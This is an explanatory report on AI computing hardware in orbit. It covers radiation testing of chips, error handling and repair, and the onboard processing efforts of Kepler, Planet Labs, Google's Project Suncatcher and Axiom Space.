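Google's test is the most informative so far. At the University of California, Davis, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues put a Trillium TPU, running in a standard server, in front of a beam of protons, each with an energy of 67 million electron volts. At the highest intensity, the chip received a year's orbital radiation dose in about nine seconds. During the exposure, it ran memory tests, calculation tests and a transformer, the type of AI model behind chatbots.

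Its high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory packaged with the processor, began to misbehave at 2 krad, almost three times the five-year dose. Everything else kept working up to 15 krad, the highest dose the team tried on a single chip. The temporary errors were more frequent. Dividing the expected 150 rad a year by the dose per error gives a rough rate in orbit:

| Error | Average dose per error | Expected rate at 150 rad a year |
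|---|---|---|
| Wrong result with no warning (transformer) | 17 rad | About 9 per chip per year |
| Memory error too large to correct | 44 rad | 3 to 4 per chip per year |
| Server crash caused by its memory | 400 rad | One in 2.7 years |
| Server crash caused by its main processor | 450 rad | One in 3 years |
| TPU crash | 5,000 rad | One in 33 years |

This is fairly good evidence that total dose is not a problem, at least for this chip in low orbits. Earlier NASA tests of commercial GPUs support this, with no permanent failures up to 6 krad but occasional resets. The risk of latch-up is less settled. Latch-up is caused mainly by the heavy ions in cosmic rays, which leave a much denser trail of charge than protons do, so a proton beam is only a partial test.

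*Proton Irradiation Characterization of an Open-Source ML Accelerator* (2026) describes a silent error in a smaller test. An image classifier ran without any protection on a Zynq UltraScale+, a chip with reprogrammable circuits, in a proton beam of 20 to 58 MeV. The classifier gave the same wrong answer for 39 images in a row, naming a category that none of the test images belonged to. The program kept running at its normal pace, and the system log, a limited memory test and the power readings showed nothing unusual. The fault lasted until a scheduled reload of the chip's circuit design. The test delivered decades' worth of orbital protons, so such episodes should be rare in flight, but a satellite that monitored only crashes and power would have missed this one.

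Storage may fail before the processor does. *Learning in Orbit* (2026), a paper about training an AI model on a spacecraft, includes beam tests of solid-state drives from 2022. A Jetson Nano, an older relative of Orin, wrote data to each drive and read it back while 202-MeV protons struck the drive. At 500 km, the best drive would need a power cycle about once every two years and would have about a 10% chance of failing permanently in that time. The other makes hung ten times as often, and the beam destroyed one of them. The Jetson was there to run the tests, which did not measure its own radiation tolerance. Starcloud's H100 provides evidence from orbit, but from only one GPU.

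### Living with errors

Shielding is the simplest protection against radiation, but also the heaviest. A centimeter of aluminum weighs 27 kg per square meter, so it makes sense to shield only the electronics. The tethered design saves some weight by using its cooling water and the metal housing around it as part of the shield. But the fastest cosmic rays go through any shield that a rocket could reasonably lift, and a collision inside the shield can produce a shower of new particles. Google's figure of 150 rad a year is for the dose behind a centimeter of aluminum, so the errors in the table are those that occur even with that shielding.

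Error-correcting memory handles many of the flipped bits. It stores extra check bits with the data, typically 12.5% more, and can repair one wrong bit in a block and detect two. Forethought expects hundreds of flips a day in the memory of an H100 in orbit, but only 0.01 to 0.1 errors a year that the code cannot repair. That estimate looks optimistic beside Google's measurement, which implies more than three a year. The chips differ, but Forethought also cites the Google result, as one uncorrectable error per 10 million inferences, or about three a year at one inference per second.

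Memory codes also can't catch a mistake made during a calculation, because the chip stores the wrong answer with valid check bits. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) simulated hardware faults in a GPU's logic circuits for more than three million simulator hours. Most of the numbers with flipped bits had more than one wrong bit. Other faults turned results into zeros or infinities. The findings suggest that protection designed for single flipped bits will miss many errors, although the study did not focus on radiation.

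A satellite can catch these errors by running a calculation twice and comparing the answers, which halves its computing capacity, or by running it three times and taking the majority answer. This may be excessive for inference. The model's parameters don't change during use, so the operator can reload a clean copy from time to time, and one wrong answer seldom affects the next. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues estimate about one silent error per 3 million inferences, a rate they consider probably acceptable.

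It is still unclear whether training can tolerate silent errors, because an error can enter the model's parameters and carry forward. If Rubin GPUs were as sensitive as Trillium, which is only a guess, the 72 in a Kyber Galaxy would produce almost two silent errors a day. The usual defense is to save checkpoints and restart from the last good one, but that works only if somebody notices the error.

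Turyshev's follow-up study of maintenance, *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026), arranges the responses to a fault by severity. The computer first retries the operation or resets the affected part. If that fails, it moves the work elsewhere and switches off the faulty module. The next step is to isolate the whole satellite and bring in a spare. After that, the cluster drops its less important work.

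### Repair, weight and the downlink

Chips also fail for ordinary reasons. Forethought assumes a failure rate of about 9% a year, based on one of Meta's GPU clusters on the ground. At that rate, an orbital data center without repairs would lose 38% of its computing capacity in five years, while still carrying panels and radiators for the failed chips. Forethought proposes accepting the losses and launching replacements. Turyshev proposes robotic servicing instead, with a 1-megawatt cluster needing about 400 service operations a year, most of them planned upgrades, and 5 to 9 metric tons of supplies. Forethought does not expect repairs in orbit to be feasible in the foreseeable future, and its cruder plan seems more likely for the first generation.

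The weight of the equipment around the chips is also a problem. In Turyshev's first study, a complete orbital data center weighs 34 to 59 kg per kilowatt of computing. At 200 kilowatts, that is 7 to 12 metric tons, while Nvidia says Kyber Galaxy itself weighs about half a ton. Tomaswick (2026) notes in *The Physics Wall Facing Orbital AI Data Centers* that a 1-megawatt satellite would not fit inside many rockets' nose cones. Turyshev therefore treats clusters of smaller satellites as the realistic design. Each small satellite needs its own steering, radios and structure, which adds weight, but losing one removes less of the total capacity.

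Finally, computing in orbit is limited by how fast data can be sent to the ground. Laser downlinks have reached 200 gigabits per second in demonstrations, but clouds and gaps between ground stations cut the sustained rate to about 13 to 26, according to Tomaswick. That is plenty for text questions and answers but poorly suited to work that constantly exchanges large files with the ground. Turyshev therefore expects computing in orbit to succeed first where the data already is, on imaging satellites like Planet's or in relay networks like Kepler's. General computing for customers on Earth, which Starcloud hopes to provide, has to overcome weight, limited downlink speed and hardware loss all at once.

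## Kepler Communications: processors on a laser relay network

Kepler Communications, a Toronto company founded in 2015, runs satellites that relay data for other satellites. It would need most of this equipment even if it sold no computing, so adding processors is fairly cheap.

The relay network consists of ten satellites, which launched together on a SpaceX Falcon 9 rideshare on 11 January 2026. Via Satellite (2026) reported that they were headed for a dawn–dusk orbit. Each weighs about 300 kg and has at least four laser terminals, according to Kepler Communications' *Kepler Announces Launch Date for First Tranche of Optical Satellites* (2025). Kepler has launched 33 satellites in all, including earlier ones that tested the laser links. Deutscher (2026), in *Satellite developer Kepler raises $430M in funding*, counts 12 in the relay network, but Kepler's own announcements consistently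 give ten.

### How an image reaches the ground

*Kepler lève 615 M$ CA pour développer les communications spatiales* (Junet, 2026) gives the example of a customer's satellite photographing a flood in Quebec. If the satellite has a clear line of sight to a Kepler satellite, it can send the image there by laser immediately instead of waiting until it next passes over a ground station.

The customer's satellite needs its own laser terminal for this, so an older satellite with only a radio can't use the laser links. Kepler's terminals are compatible with the standard of the Space Development Agency, which buys satellite networks for the American military, so other manufacturers' terminals can connect to them.

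The two terminals first have to find each other. BetaKit's *Kepler Communications’ space-based data centres come online* reports that Kepler's chief executive, Mina Mitry, compared this to pointing a laser at a baseball 6,500 km away while moving at 7.5 km per second. The aim can be a little looser than that, because a typical beam spreads to a few hundred meters across over that distance. But only the light that lands on the other satellite's small telescope is useful, and both terminals have to keep tracking each other as they move.

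From there the image travels much as it would on the internet. Kepler's network splits data into addressed packets, which pass from satellite to satellite until they reach one with a ground station in view. Ten satellites spaced evenly around an orbit 600 km up would be about 4,300 km apart, which light covers in 14 milliseconds. A trip halfway around the ring would take less than a tenth of a second. Most of the delay comes from waiting for a link to open at either end and from any processing on the way.

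Kepler has tested the final laser link, from orbit to the ground, with more than ten ground stations on several continents, according to Kepler Communications' *Kepler Delivers Optical Infrastructure for Real-Time Space Operations* (2026). If clouds cover one station, the network can send the data to another.

An AI model on a Kepler satellite can also trace the edge of the flood, and the satellite can send that outline down before the full image. Junet thinks the result to watch is the time between taking an image and receiving it on the ground. Kepler does not appear to have published a measurement of that time.

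One ring of satellites also leaves gaps. Two satellites at 600 km lose sight of each other behind the Earth when they are more than about 5,400 km apart. Kepler's ring follows the line between day and night, so a satellite that crosses the equator in mid-morning, as many imaging satellites do, would lose contact on each pass over the tropics. By a rough calculation, the ring can reach about 70% of the positions a satellite at that height could occupy. In 2023, Kepler planned two rings nearly at right angles, which would close most of the gaps. Deutscher reports that the satellites due in 2028 will extend coverage to 95% of low Earth orbit.

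### Forty small processors

Each satellite carries terabytes of solid-state storage and four of Nvidia's Jetson Orin modules, for a total of 40 modules in the network. On 16 March 2026, the same day as Nvidia's announcement, Kepler announced in *Kepler Deploys First Space-Based, Scalable Cloud Infrastructure Powered by NVIDIA* (2026) that this computing system had passed its initial checks in orbit.

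Kepler has not said which version of Jetson Orin it uses. Four of the largest modules draw at most 240 watts, about a third of the 700-watt maximum rating for the server version of the H100, a data center GPU. A 300-kg satellite can easily carry the solar panel needed to supply 240 watts in full sunlight, about a square meter, and the radiator needed to shed the heat, about a third of a square meter.

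The 40 modules would draw up to 2.4 kilowatts, as much as three or four H100s. Their combined peak rate would be 11 quadrillion 8-bit operations per second, about the same as three H100s measured the same way. With the smaller Orin NX, both totals would be less than half as large. The American Bazaar described the network in April as the largest computing cluster in orbit, which shows how little computing power was in orbit at the time.

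A single job can't easily use all of that power. In a data center, GPUs a few meters apart can split a large AI model and exchange results many times for every word of an answer. Between neighboring Kepler satellites, each exchange would take at least 14 milliseconds, so a model that needed a hundred exchanges per word would spend more than a second on each word. Kepler says its software can spread a job over several satellites, but the network is much better suited to many small, independent jobs.

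Sacra's investor research paper *Kepler's Network-Native Orbital Mesh* attributes the company's advantage to its network rather than the number of processors. If one satellite fails, Kepler can move its work to another, whereas a company with a single satellite has no spare. This seems fair, since Kepler's hardware is modest and anyone can buy it.

Kepler's satellites mainly relay data, although BetaKit's headline calls them data centers. The system is better described as edge computing that other companies can rent.

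### What the processors do

Kepler uses some of the computing to run its own network. SatNow's *Kepler Communications Launches First Tranche of Optical Relay Satellites* lists secure routing among the modules' uses, and Kepler's March announcement adds "autonomous network operations." The satellites' positions are predictable, so software can plan most of the links in advance, but it has to change the plan when a terminal fails, clouds cover a ground station or a customer sends more data than expected. A satellite that can change the plan on board doesn't have to wait for instructions from a control center.

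This work may not need a GPU. Ordinary processors have routed internet traffic for decades, and each Jetson module also contains one. Kepler has not explained which parts of its network management use the GPUs, or how much of the capacity it keeps for itself.

Customers can run their own AI models on the satellites. SatNews (2026) gives examples such as spotting wildfires and flagging unusual activity at sea. A model's findings can also trigger a closer look by a sensor, with no need to wait for an operator. Several customers can use the system at once, and Kepler's software keeps their work separate.

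The data may also come from a sensor on the Kepler satellite itself. The German company OroraTech has heat sensors on Kepler satellites to look for wildfires (Reevely, 2026, *Kepler raises US$430M to launch hundreds more satellites and hire 1,000 people*). OroraTech doesn't have to build a satellite for these sensors, and their readings are on the network as soon as they are produced.

A customer that wants more than a share of the Jetson modules can buy or lease a separate computing payload. *Kepler Announces On-Orbit Compute Capacity on Optical Data Relay Network* names Axiom Space as the buyer of two of these payloads.

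### Services and customers

Kepler opened the network in stages. The computing system was working by March. Developments Today's *Orbital compute is starting to look less theoretical*, which summarizes an April TechCrunch article, reported that it was already serving customers. On 24 August, Kepler announced that the relay network was delivering commercial service worldwide as the satellites completed their checks. Via Satellite's *Kepler Launches Service on its New Optical Data Relay Constellation* (2026) treated the announcement as the start of service. That is the safest start date for the network as a whole, although some customers evidently began earlier.

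| Service | Stage in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Laser relay between satellites and to the ground | Running |
| Computing on the Jetson Orin modules | Running |
| Carrying customers' sensors | Running for OroraTech; more on order for 2028 |
| Laser relay to aircraft | Demonstrated once |
| Sophia Space's operating system on Kepler's computers | Test upload due by the end of 2026 |
| Laser links of up to 100 gigabits per second | Announced for 2028 |
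| Kepler's own sensors for tracking missiles and jets | Announced |

The evidence that the processors are running comes mostly from Kepler itself. The company has not published figures for how much the processors are used, how often the laser links fail or what it charges.

Kepler had 18 customers in April, according to The American Bazaar, with Sophia Space the newest. That number covers the whole company, including customers who only relay data or place sensors on the satellites. It may also include some who had signed contracts but not yet used any services. The number could grow because the satellite manufacturer NanoAvionics agreed in February to offer Kepler's relay and computing services to its own customers (Earth Imaging Journal, 2026).

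Kepler has not published a later customer count. In *Kepler raises $615 million to build defence sensing network in orbit* (Ladurantaye, 2026), Mitry said the business had grown tenfold "by every measure," including revenue and number of customers. This is hard to interpret without a starting figure. If the 18 customers were the result of tenfold growth, Kepler would have had about two a year earlier.

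### The $430 million round and the next satellites

On 30 November 2026 Kepler announced that it had raised US$430 million (C$615 million). Boucher (2026), in *Kepler Series D raises $615 million, may be Canada's first space unicorn*, notes that this is more than four times the size of its previous round, in 2023. Kepler has now raised over US$650 million in total.

Georgian, a Canadian investment firm, led the all-equity round. Three Canadian public institutions supplied US$141 million, almost a third of the total. The Canada Infrastructure Bank, which had never bought shares in a company before, contributed US$91 million of that public money. Mitry wanted a Canadian lead investor because Kepler presents itself to governments as a neutral alternative to American networks. He would not give Reevely a more specific valuation than "many unicorns," meaning several billion dollars.

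The money is meant to pay for a third generation of satellites, Mark 3, with more computing power and better sensors. Kepler plans to launch about 30 of them in 2028 and more in 2029 and 2030. It has not said which processors they will use. It also intends to hire about 1,000 people over three years and move into a factory ten times the size of its current one.

A large share will go to defense. Kepler wants to detect and track missiles and fast jets from orbit, the task for which onboard computing has its clearest advantage. Ladurantaye says these targets travel at Mach 15 or more, a speed that some missiles reach but no jet comes close to. At about 5 km per second, such a missile would travel 3,000 km during a ten-minute wait for a ground station. A satellite that identifies the missile onboard can send a warning over the relay network within seconds.

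Published accounts of Kepler's plans differ widely. Deutscher reports growth of ten satellites every two years, while Mitry spoke to Reevely of hundreds more. The slower rate resembles Kepler's plans from March, when it expected to launch a new group every two years, and the figure of about 30 in 2028 is more recent. Building hundreds would almost certainly take more money than this round raised. If a new employee costs US$100,000 a year, 1,000 of them would cost US$100 million annually, not counting the cost of satellites. Mitry expects to raise more within six to twelve months.

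Some customers have already booked places on the 2028 satellites. OroraTech has ordered ten more heat sensors, and Vyoma, another German company, will put sensors on ten of the satellites to track traffic in orbit. The new satellites will also support HydRON, the European Space Agency's project for a laser communications network in space.

The 2028 satellites are due to fly on several Falcon 9 missions and one Neutron, a new rocket from Rocket Lab. Kepler Communications' *Kepler Selects Rocket Lab’s Neutron for First Dedicated Launch* (2026) gives the date only as "no earlier than 2028." Neutron had not yet flown when Kepler booked it in August, and SpaceQ reported that its first flight could slip into early 2027. Because the satellites are spread over several rockets, a late Neutron would delay only some of them. Kepler's own schedule has slipped before. In 2023 it planned to launch the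 relay network in 2024 and open it to customers in early 2025, but it announced commercial service about a year and a half later than that.

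## Planet Labs: analysing images on the satellite and on the ground

Three NASA scientists founded Planet Labs in 2010, and the company says it now operates the largest fleet of imaging satellites. Most are SuperDoves, small satellites that together photograph nearly all of the Earth's land every day at about 3 meters per pixel. The larger Pelicans photograph places that customers choose, at about 50 centimeters per pixel. An airliner 35 meters long spans about 12 pixels in a SuperDove image and 70 in a Pelican image. Planet's customers include farming and forestry businesses, finance companies and intelligence agencies.

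Most of the delay comes after the satellite takes the picture. The satellite has to wait for a ground station, and then computers on the ground correct the image before a person or an AI model analyzes it. These computers have traditionally processed images in batches, so a new image may also have to wait to be processed.

A Pelican image of a 10 km by 10 km area has about 400 million pixels. Pelicans record six bands, or ranges of color, so at two bytes per band for each pixel, the image takes up almost 5 gigabytes before compression. A list of the positions of a hundred aircraft in the image would take up a few kilobytes, about a millionth as much.

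### From image to alert

Planet wants its satellites to do all their image processing in orbit. A camera first produces a grid of raw brightness values for each spectral band. Software can then correct these values for differences between the camera's detectors and for haze in the atmosphere.

Another correction, geo-rectification, matches the pixels to places on a map. It uses the satellite's position, the direction of the camera and the height of the terrain. At an altitude of 500 km, an error of a hundredth of a degree in the camera's direction shifts the image by almost 90 meters, enough to put a ship on the wrong side of a pier.

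To detect objects, a neural network typically processes the image in small tiles. It draws a box around each object it recognizes and gives the box a label and a confidence score. The operator sets the threshold score a box needs to count as a detection. Lowering the threshold catches more real objects but also causes more false alarms.

The satellite then turns the boxes into map coordinates and sends them down as an alert. Planet (2026) lists this step, called geo-rectification, after detection, which could save work because the satellite would need exact coordinates only for the objects it has found. The alert can be a GeoJSON file (a short text file of coordinates and labels) or a GeoTIFF (an image with map coordinates built in). Planet plans to use links between satellites so that an alert doesn't have to wait for a ground station.

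The software runs in Docker containers, which keep programs separate. This should make it easier to replace an AI model without disturbing the rest of the satellite's software. Planet designed the full sequence to run in orbit, but its April 2026 announcement reported a result only for the detection step.

### Nvidia processors on the Pelicans

Planet (2024) announced in June 2024 that Pelican-2 would carry an Nvidia Jetson, and later Pelicans have carried one too.

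| Satellites | Launch | Nvidia processor |
|---|---|---|
| Pelican-2 | 2025 | Jetson, according to the 2024 plan |
| Pelican-3 and Pelican-4 | 2025 | Jetson; Planet specifies Orin for Pelican-4 |
| Pelican-5 and Pelican-6 | 2025 | Jetson |
| Three more first-generation Pelicans | May 2026 | Jetson |
| Pelican-11, a test satellite for the second generation | Mid-2026 | Not named |
| Second-generation Pelicans | Planned to start in late 2026 | Thor |
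| Owl | Planned | Thor |

The launch announcements for Pelican-3 through Pelican-6 mention only "Jetson," which is a product family. The specific model is probably Orin in all four satellites. One of the three satellites launched in May belongs to a program for the Swedish armed forces, according to Planet (2026).

In March, Planet wrote that it had tested an "NVIDIA IGX Jetson Thor module" for use in space. The phrase combines the names of two products, IGX Thor and Jetson Thor. Planet did not say that the test took place in orbit, so it may have happened on the ground.

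Planet does not appear to have put Nvidia processors on its SuperDoves. If it has not, its best-known product, daily images of the whole Earth, must still be sent to the ground before anyone can analyze it. Owl may change this, because Planet is developing it for frequent imaging of large areas.

### The first onboard detection

Planet made its first successful onboard detection on 25 March 2026, nine days after Nvidia's announcement and 21 months after Planet first said it would fly a Jetson. Pelican-4 photographed the airport at Alice Springs in central Australia, and an AI model on the satellite's Jetson Orin detected the airplanes. Airlines store unused planes there in the open desert, which made it a convenient test site.

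Planet reported that the model was 80% accurate on raw imagery. That could mean the model found 80% of the airplanes (recall) or that 80% of its detections were airplanes (precision). A model can do well on one and badly on the other. For example, a model that marks every bright object on the tarmac will find all the airplanes but also mark many trucks. Planet said it was working to improve both measures, but did not publish separate figures or the number of airplanes in the image.

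How much the errors matter depends on what the satellite does with the image. If it sends an alert first and the full image later, software on the ground can find the airplanes it missed. If it deletes images in which it finds nothing, any airplanes it missed in them can't be recovered. A model that is right about 80% of the time is good enough for sending alerts but risky for deciding which images to delete.

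Planet has not published a measured delay between taking an image and delivering an alert. It wrote that detection took "moments," while Marshall said the technology could cut the time to a possible answer from hours to minutes. Most of that saving would come from not having to download the full image and process it on the ground, so detection speed is a poor guide to the total delay.

Satellite Today (2026) repeated Planet's description of the test as one of the first times an imaging satellite had analyzed its own pictures with AI. That description is fair, though the test was not the first. The European Space Agency's Φ-sat-1 used an AI model to filter out cloudy images in 2020, on a much less powerful chip.

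### How CorrDiff works

CorrDiff, the Nvidia software that Marshall named in March, instead adds fine detail to coarse data. Mardani, Brenowitz and colleagues developed it for weather maps of Taiwan in *Residual Corrective Diffusion Modeling for Km-scale Atmospheric Downscaling* (2023). Global weather data has one value about every 25 km, which is too coarse to show how wind and rain vary between a mountain and the next valley. Weather agencies usually fill in the detail with a regional simulation that needs a great deal of computing. CorrDiff was trained on three years of such simulations and produces similar maps with a value every 2 km.

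Many different fine maps are consistent with the same coarse map. A thunderstorm, for example, could be in any of several valleys. CorrDiff deals with this in two stages:

fine map = average + correction

The first stage is a neural network that predicts the average of all the fine maps that could match the coarse one. The average captures effects that follow reliably from the landscape, such as colder air on mountaintops. But it is blurry, because a storm that could be in any of five valleys appears as light rain in all of them.

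The second stage is a diffusion model, the kind of AI behind many image generators. During training, engineers add random noise to real examples and the model learns to remove it. To make a new map, CorrDiff starts from pure noise and gradually removes it in about a dozen steps, using the coarse map as a guide, until a plausible correction is left. Starting from different noise gives a different correction, so repeated runs produce a range of possible maps.

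Mardani and colleagues first tried using a diffusion model for the whole task, but it learned slowly and produced incoherent patterns. Splitting the task makes it easier, for a reason that follows from a standard result in statistics, the law of total variance. If *x* is the fine map, *y* the coarse one and *r* the correction, then:

var(*r*) = E[var(*x* | *y*)] ≤ var(*x*)

Part of the variation among fine maps can be predicted from the coarse map. The first stage handles that part, so the diffusion model has to learn only the rest. The equality assumes that the first stage predicts the average exactly, but a real network only approximates it.

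Other researchers have since reused the method. *China Regional 3km Downscaling Based on Residual Corrective Diffusion Model* (2025) applies it to weather over China, and *Diffusion-Based Super-Resolution of Adriatic Sea Oceanographic Fields* (2026) applies it to conditions in the Adriatic Sea.

In the Taiwan tests, simply interpolating the coarse data gave an average temperature error of 0.97 degrees. The first stage reduced the error to 0.64 degrees, and the average of 32 complete CorrDiff runs had an error of 0.65. The second stage therefore did not improve average temperature accuracy, but it made the maps look more like real weather, especially the rain patterns, and gave a range of possible outcomes instead of one.

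CorrDiff struggled with rare events. For Typhoon Haikui in 2023, it raised the peak wind speed, averaged around the storm's center, from 22 meters per second in the coarse data to 33, compared with 45 in the detailed simulation. Its 32 runs also varied too little, so the correct value often fell outside their range.

### Generated detail in satellite images

Planet is applying CorrDiff to PlanetScope images, the daily pictures from its smaller satellites, to produce images with finer detail than the cameras recorded, a process called super-resolution. Planet says it will train the software on its own archive and use it to improve both old and new images, which suggests that CorrDiff will run mainly on the ground. Planet has not described the training data, but it could pair PlanetScope images with sharper ones of the same places from its other satellites.

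This should be easier than weather in one respect. Mardani and colleagues call sharpening ordinary photographs a much simpler task, because it mostly means filling in detail between neighboring pixels. Planet describes its version as "physics-informed," but physics helps less with photographs than with weather. Physics limits how wind and temperature can vary across a mountain range, but it can't determine whether a truck was parked behind a warehouse.

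Some of the missing information cannot be recovered. *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (2026) tests this by adding or removing objects in sharp images and checking whether the change would still be visible after blurring. Removing a group of houses left a clear trace, so software working from the blurred image can be trusted on whether the houses are there. But images of buildings in good and bad condition became almost identical when blurred. No software could tell from the blurred image alone which condition was correct, but a model asked to sharpen it would still have to draw the buildings in one condition or the other.

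This matters after an earthquake, when an aid agency wants to know the condition of buildings. *RODS* (2025) similarly warns that generative models may add floodwater to satellite images of dry areas.

*Hallucination Score* (2025) proposes a measure of invented detail that counts a departure from the true image only as far as a person would notice something odd. That makes sense for family photographs, but in a satellite image, a believable building that doesn't exist is worse than a distorted one because people are less likely to check it.

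Mardani and colleagues note that CorrDiff's fine detail is not guaranteed to be consistent from one moment to the next. Many of Planet's customers compare pictures of the same place on different days, and they could also mistake invented differences between two sharpened images for new construction. Running CorrDiff several times and marking where the results disagree would reveal some of the guesswork. But if the range of results is as narrow as it was for Taiwan's weather, the detail would look more certain than it is.

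The best evidence for such images comes from *InfScene-SR* (2026), which tests another super-resolution method on satellite scenes. A model that labels each pixel by what it contains scored 0.755 on the sharpened images, compared with 0.758 on real high-resolution images and 0.725 on images that were simply enlarged, where 1 means the labels overlap perfectly with the correct ones. Super-resolution can therefore be useful for measuring things like the total area of a land type, where small errors tend to cancel out, but a good average score gives less assurance about any single building.

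Planet has not published a comparable test of its own CorrDiff images. Delivering the original image with every sharpened one would be safest, because customers could then see what the camera recorded.

### Faster processing on the ground

In March, Planet was also working with Nvidia to use GPUs instead of CPUs for the routine corrections that every image needs on the ground. GPUs suit these corrections well because the corrections repeat the same arithmetic for millions of pixels. The software uses CUDA, so Planet can run it in the cloud, at a ground station or on a satellite.

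NVIDIA claimed that its GPU for ground processing, the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition, analyzes large image archives up to 100 times as fast as "legacy CPU-based batch systems." The company did not say which CPU it tested, how many processors were on each side or what the task was, so nobody can check the figure. The word "legacy" suggests an old system, and a modern CPU would probably narrow the gap.

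A hundredfold gain is believable for a single step such as haze correction, but less so for a whole job. Suppose 5% of a job's time is spent reading files from storage, which the GPU can't speed up. Even if everything else runs 100 times as fast, the whole job will be only about 17 times as fast.

Planet itself claims a larger speedup, saying that Nvidia's platforms turn raw pixels into usable findings in a few seconds instead of hours. A 100-fold speedup would cut one hour to 36 seconds, so Planet must be counting something besides the speed of one GPU. It may be including the time that images used to spend waiting for their batch, or spreading the work over many GPUs.

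Planet is also preparing its archive for a new kind of search, in which a customer could pick one illegal mine, for example, and ask for other places that look like it. An AI model converts each piece of an image into an embedding, a list of numbers that describes what the piece shows, and similar places get similar lists. Computing embeddings for an archive of many petabytes (millions of gigabytes) takes a lot of processing, but it can be done on the ground, so faster computers there matter more to this part of Planet's business than Nvidia's hardware in orbit.

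### Google's Project Suncatcher

Planet is also involved in Project Suncatcher, Google's research program for AI computing in space, which uses Google's TPUs instead of Nvidia's AI chips. Google built the first prototype satellite with Planet, according to *Our Project Suncatcher prototype satellite is in orbit* (Beals, 2026). It launched on 1 October 2026 on Transporter-18, a SpaceX rideshare. *Google tests AI chips in orbit with Project Suncatcher satellite* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Planet was responsible for getting the satellite running, after which Google would test the chips. The mission is meant to last a year.

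Those first checks took about three weeks. In late October the satellite ran Gemma 4, one of Google's AI models, and sent back a haiku about being in space. Beals (2026), in *We’ve received our first response from the Project Suncatcher prototype satellite*, called the haiku the first AI response from a data center TPU in orbit. That claim applies only to TPUs, as Starcloud's Nvidia H100 was already in space.

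According to *Google’s Suncatcher satellite runs Gemma 4 in orbit and writes a haiku* (Stanciuc, 2026), the prototype's kilowatt of solar power can run only one of its four TPUs at a time, for about 20 minutes. Earlier reports, including Rojas's, gave the limit as 15 minutes and attributed it to heat rather than power. Both heat and power may limit the running time. Travis Beals, who leads the project, called the satellite "a very minimal test."

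If the chips withstand heat and radiation, Google plans to launch two more satellites in 2027. They will have more power and will test a laser link between them.

A much larger launch is due in the first quarter of 2029 on New Glenn, the heavy rocket of Jeff Bezos's company Blue Origin. Google and Blue Origin announced the agreement on 19 November 2026. *We’re partnering with Blue Origin on our first heavy-lift Project Suncatcher launch* (Beals, 2026) describes it as the project's first launch on a heavy rocket. Each satellite should have about as much computing capacity as a data center rack, according to *Google Selects Blue Origin for 2029 Orbital AI Satellite Launch* (EconoTimes, 2026). It is unclear whether Planet will help build the satellites.

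## Axiom Space: data center nodes on satellites and space stations

Axiom Space, a Houston company, works mainly in human spaceflight. It has flown four private astronaut missions to the International Space Station (ISS) and plans a fifth for 2027, according to Foust's *The commercial space station competition finally begins* (2026). It also makes spacesuits for NASA and is building Axiom Station, a commercial successor to the ISS. As a sideline, Axiom wants to rent out storage and processing in orbit to satellites and to people running experiments on its station.

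Axiom calls its installations "orbital data center nodes." Those in orbit so far are computers aboard spacecraft that mainly serve other purposes, so they are closer to rentable edge computing, like Kepler's processors.

| Unit | Location | Processor | Storage | Laser link | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AxDCU-1 | ISS | Not published | Not published | Due to share the ISS node's | In orbit since August 2025 |
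| Nodes 1 and 2 | Two Kepler satellites | Not published | Not published | 2.5 gigabits per second | In orbit since January 2026 |
| ISS node | ISS | Microchip PIC64-HPSC | Over 1 petabyte | 2.5 gigabits per second | Planned for 2027 |
| Station data center | Axiom Station | Not published | Not published | Planned | No earlier than 2028 |

### The prototype on the ISS

Axiom's first computer in orbit was a Snowcone, a portable storage and computing device from Amazon Web Services, which went to the ISS with the company's first private crew in 2022. On its web page about orbital data centers, Axiom claims that the device ran the first commercial AI inference in orbit. The claim depends on the word "commercial", because the European satellite Φ-sat-1 had run an AI model in orbit in 2020.

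Axiom next built a prototype, Axiom Data Center Unit-1 (AxDCU-1), with the software company Red Hat. It was due to launch in spring 2025 but flew on a SpaceX cargo mission on 24 August, according to TechRadar. Red Hat's Tony James explained in ISS National Lab's *Orbital Data Center Launching to ISS to Advance Space Computing* (2025) that researchers on the station can wait hours or days for information from the ground. A computer on board could analyze their results while an experiment is still running.

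AxDCU-1 uses Red Hat Device Edge, a set of programs for computers far from a data center. According to DCD, its main parts are a version of the Linux operating system, an automation tool and MicroShift, a small version of Kubernetes. Kubernetes is the standard software for running many separate programs on shared computers, and it restarts a program that crashes. The system can also repair some faults without an engineer. To save bandwidth, software updates contain only the parts that have changed.

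The result of the test is unclear. In its year-end review, Axiom Space (2025) described the prototype as "demonstrating initial Orbital Data Center (ODC) capabilities." But in August 2026, a year after the launch, Axiom's website still listed the test applications as ones AxDCU-1 "will conduct." Axiom does not appear to have published how long the computer has run, how often it has failed or how much time it has saved.

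### Two nodes inside Kepler's satellites

Axiom's Nodes 1 and 2 launched on 11 January 2026 with Kepler's relay network. Aviation Week's *Axiom Space To Launch Data Centers Within Kepler Laser Relay Network* (2025) describes them as payloads inside two of Kepler's satellites. Axiom calls them free-flying, meaning that they are not attached to a space station. Kepler supplies the power, steering and laser links, and Axiom has an option to buy more places on the network.

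Axiom's claim to have launched the first dedicated data center nodes in low Earth orbit is doubtful, because Starcloud already had its H100 in orbit on a satellite built for computing.

Other satellites can send data to the nodes over a laser link at up to 2.5 gigabits per second. At that rate, one of Planet's uncompressed Pelican images would take about 15 seconds to arrive. Axiom's website gives the speed as 2.5 giga*bytes* per second, eight times as fast, but this is almost certainly a mistake. Axiom's announcement of the nodes gave the speed in gigabits (Axiom Space, 2025), and Aviation Week reported the same figure for Kepler's network.

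Axiom has not published any results from the nodes or named a customer that has used them. Before launch, its co-founder Kam Ghaffarian said they would "soon be open for business" and that Axiom had agreements with "users around the world." The terms of a state grant suggest that much of the work remained. The Texas Space Commission is paying up to $5.5 million toward the project, which includes setting up a multi-cloud environment on the first nodes so that customers can use software from several cloud providers. That work is scheduled to run until August 2027. Axiom was also due to finish prototypes of space-hardened servers by November 2026, but it does not appear to have announced any.

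### Which Nvidia product Axiom uses

No published source seems to name the Nvidia product that Axiom uses. Axiom's announcements don't mention an Nvidia part, and the web page where Nvidia listed Axiom as a partner in November is no more specific than the March release.

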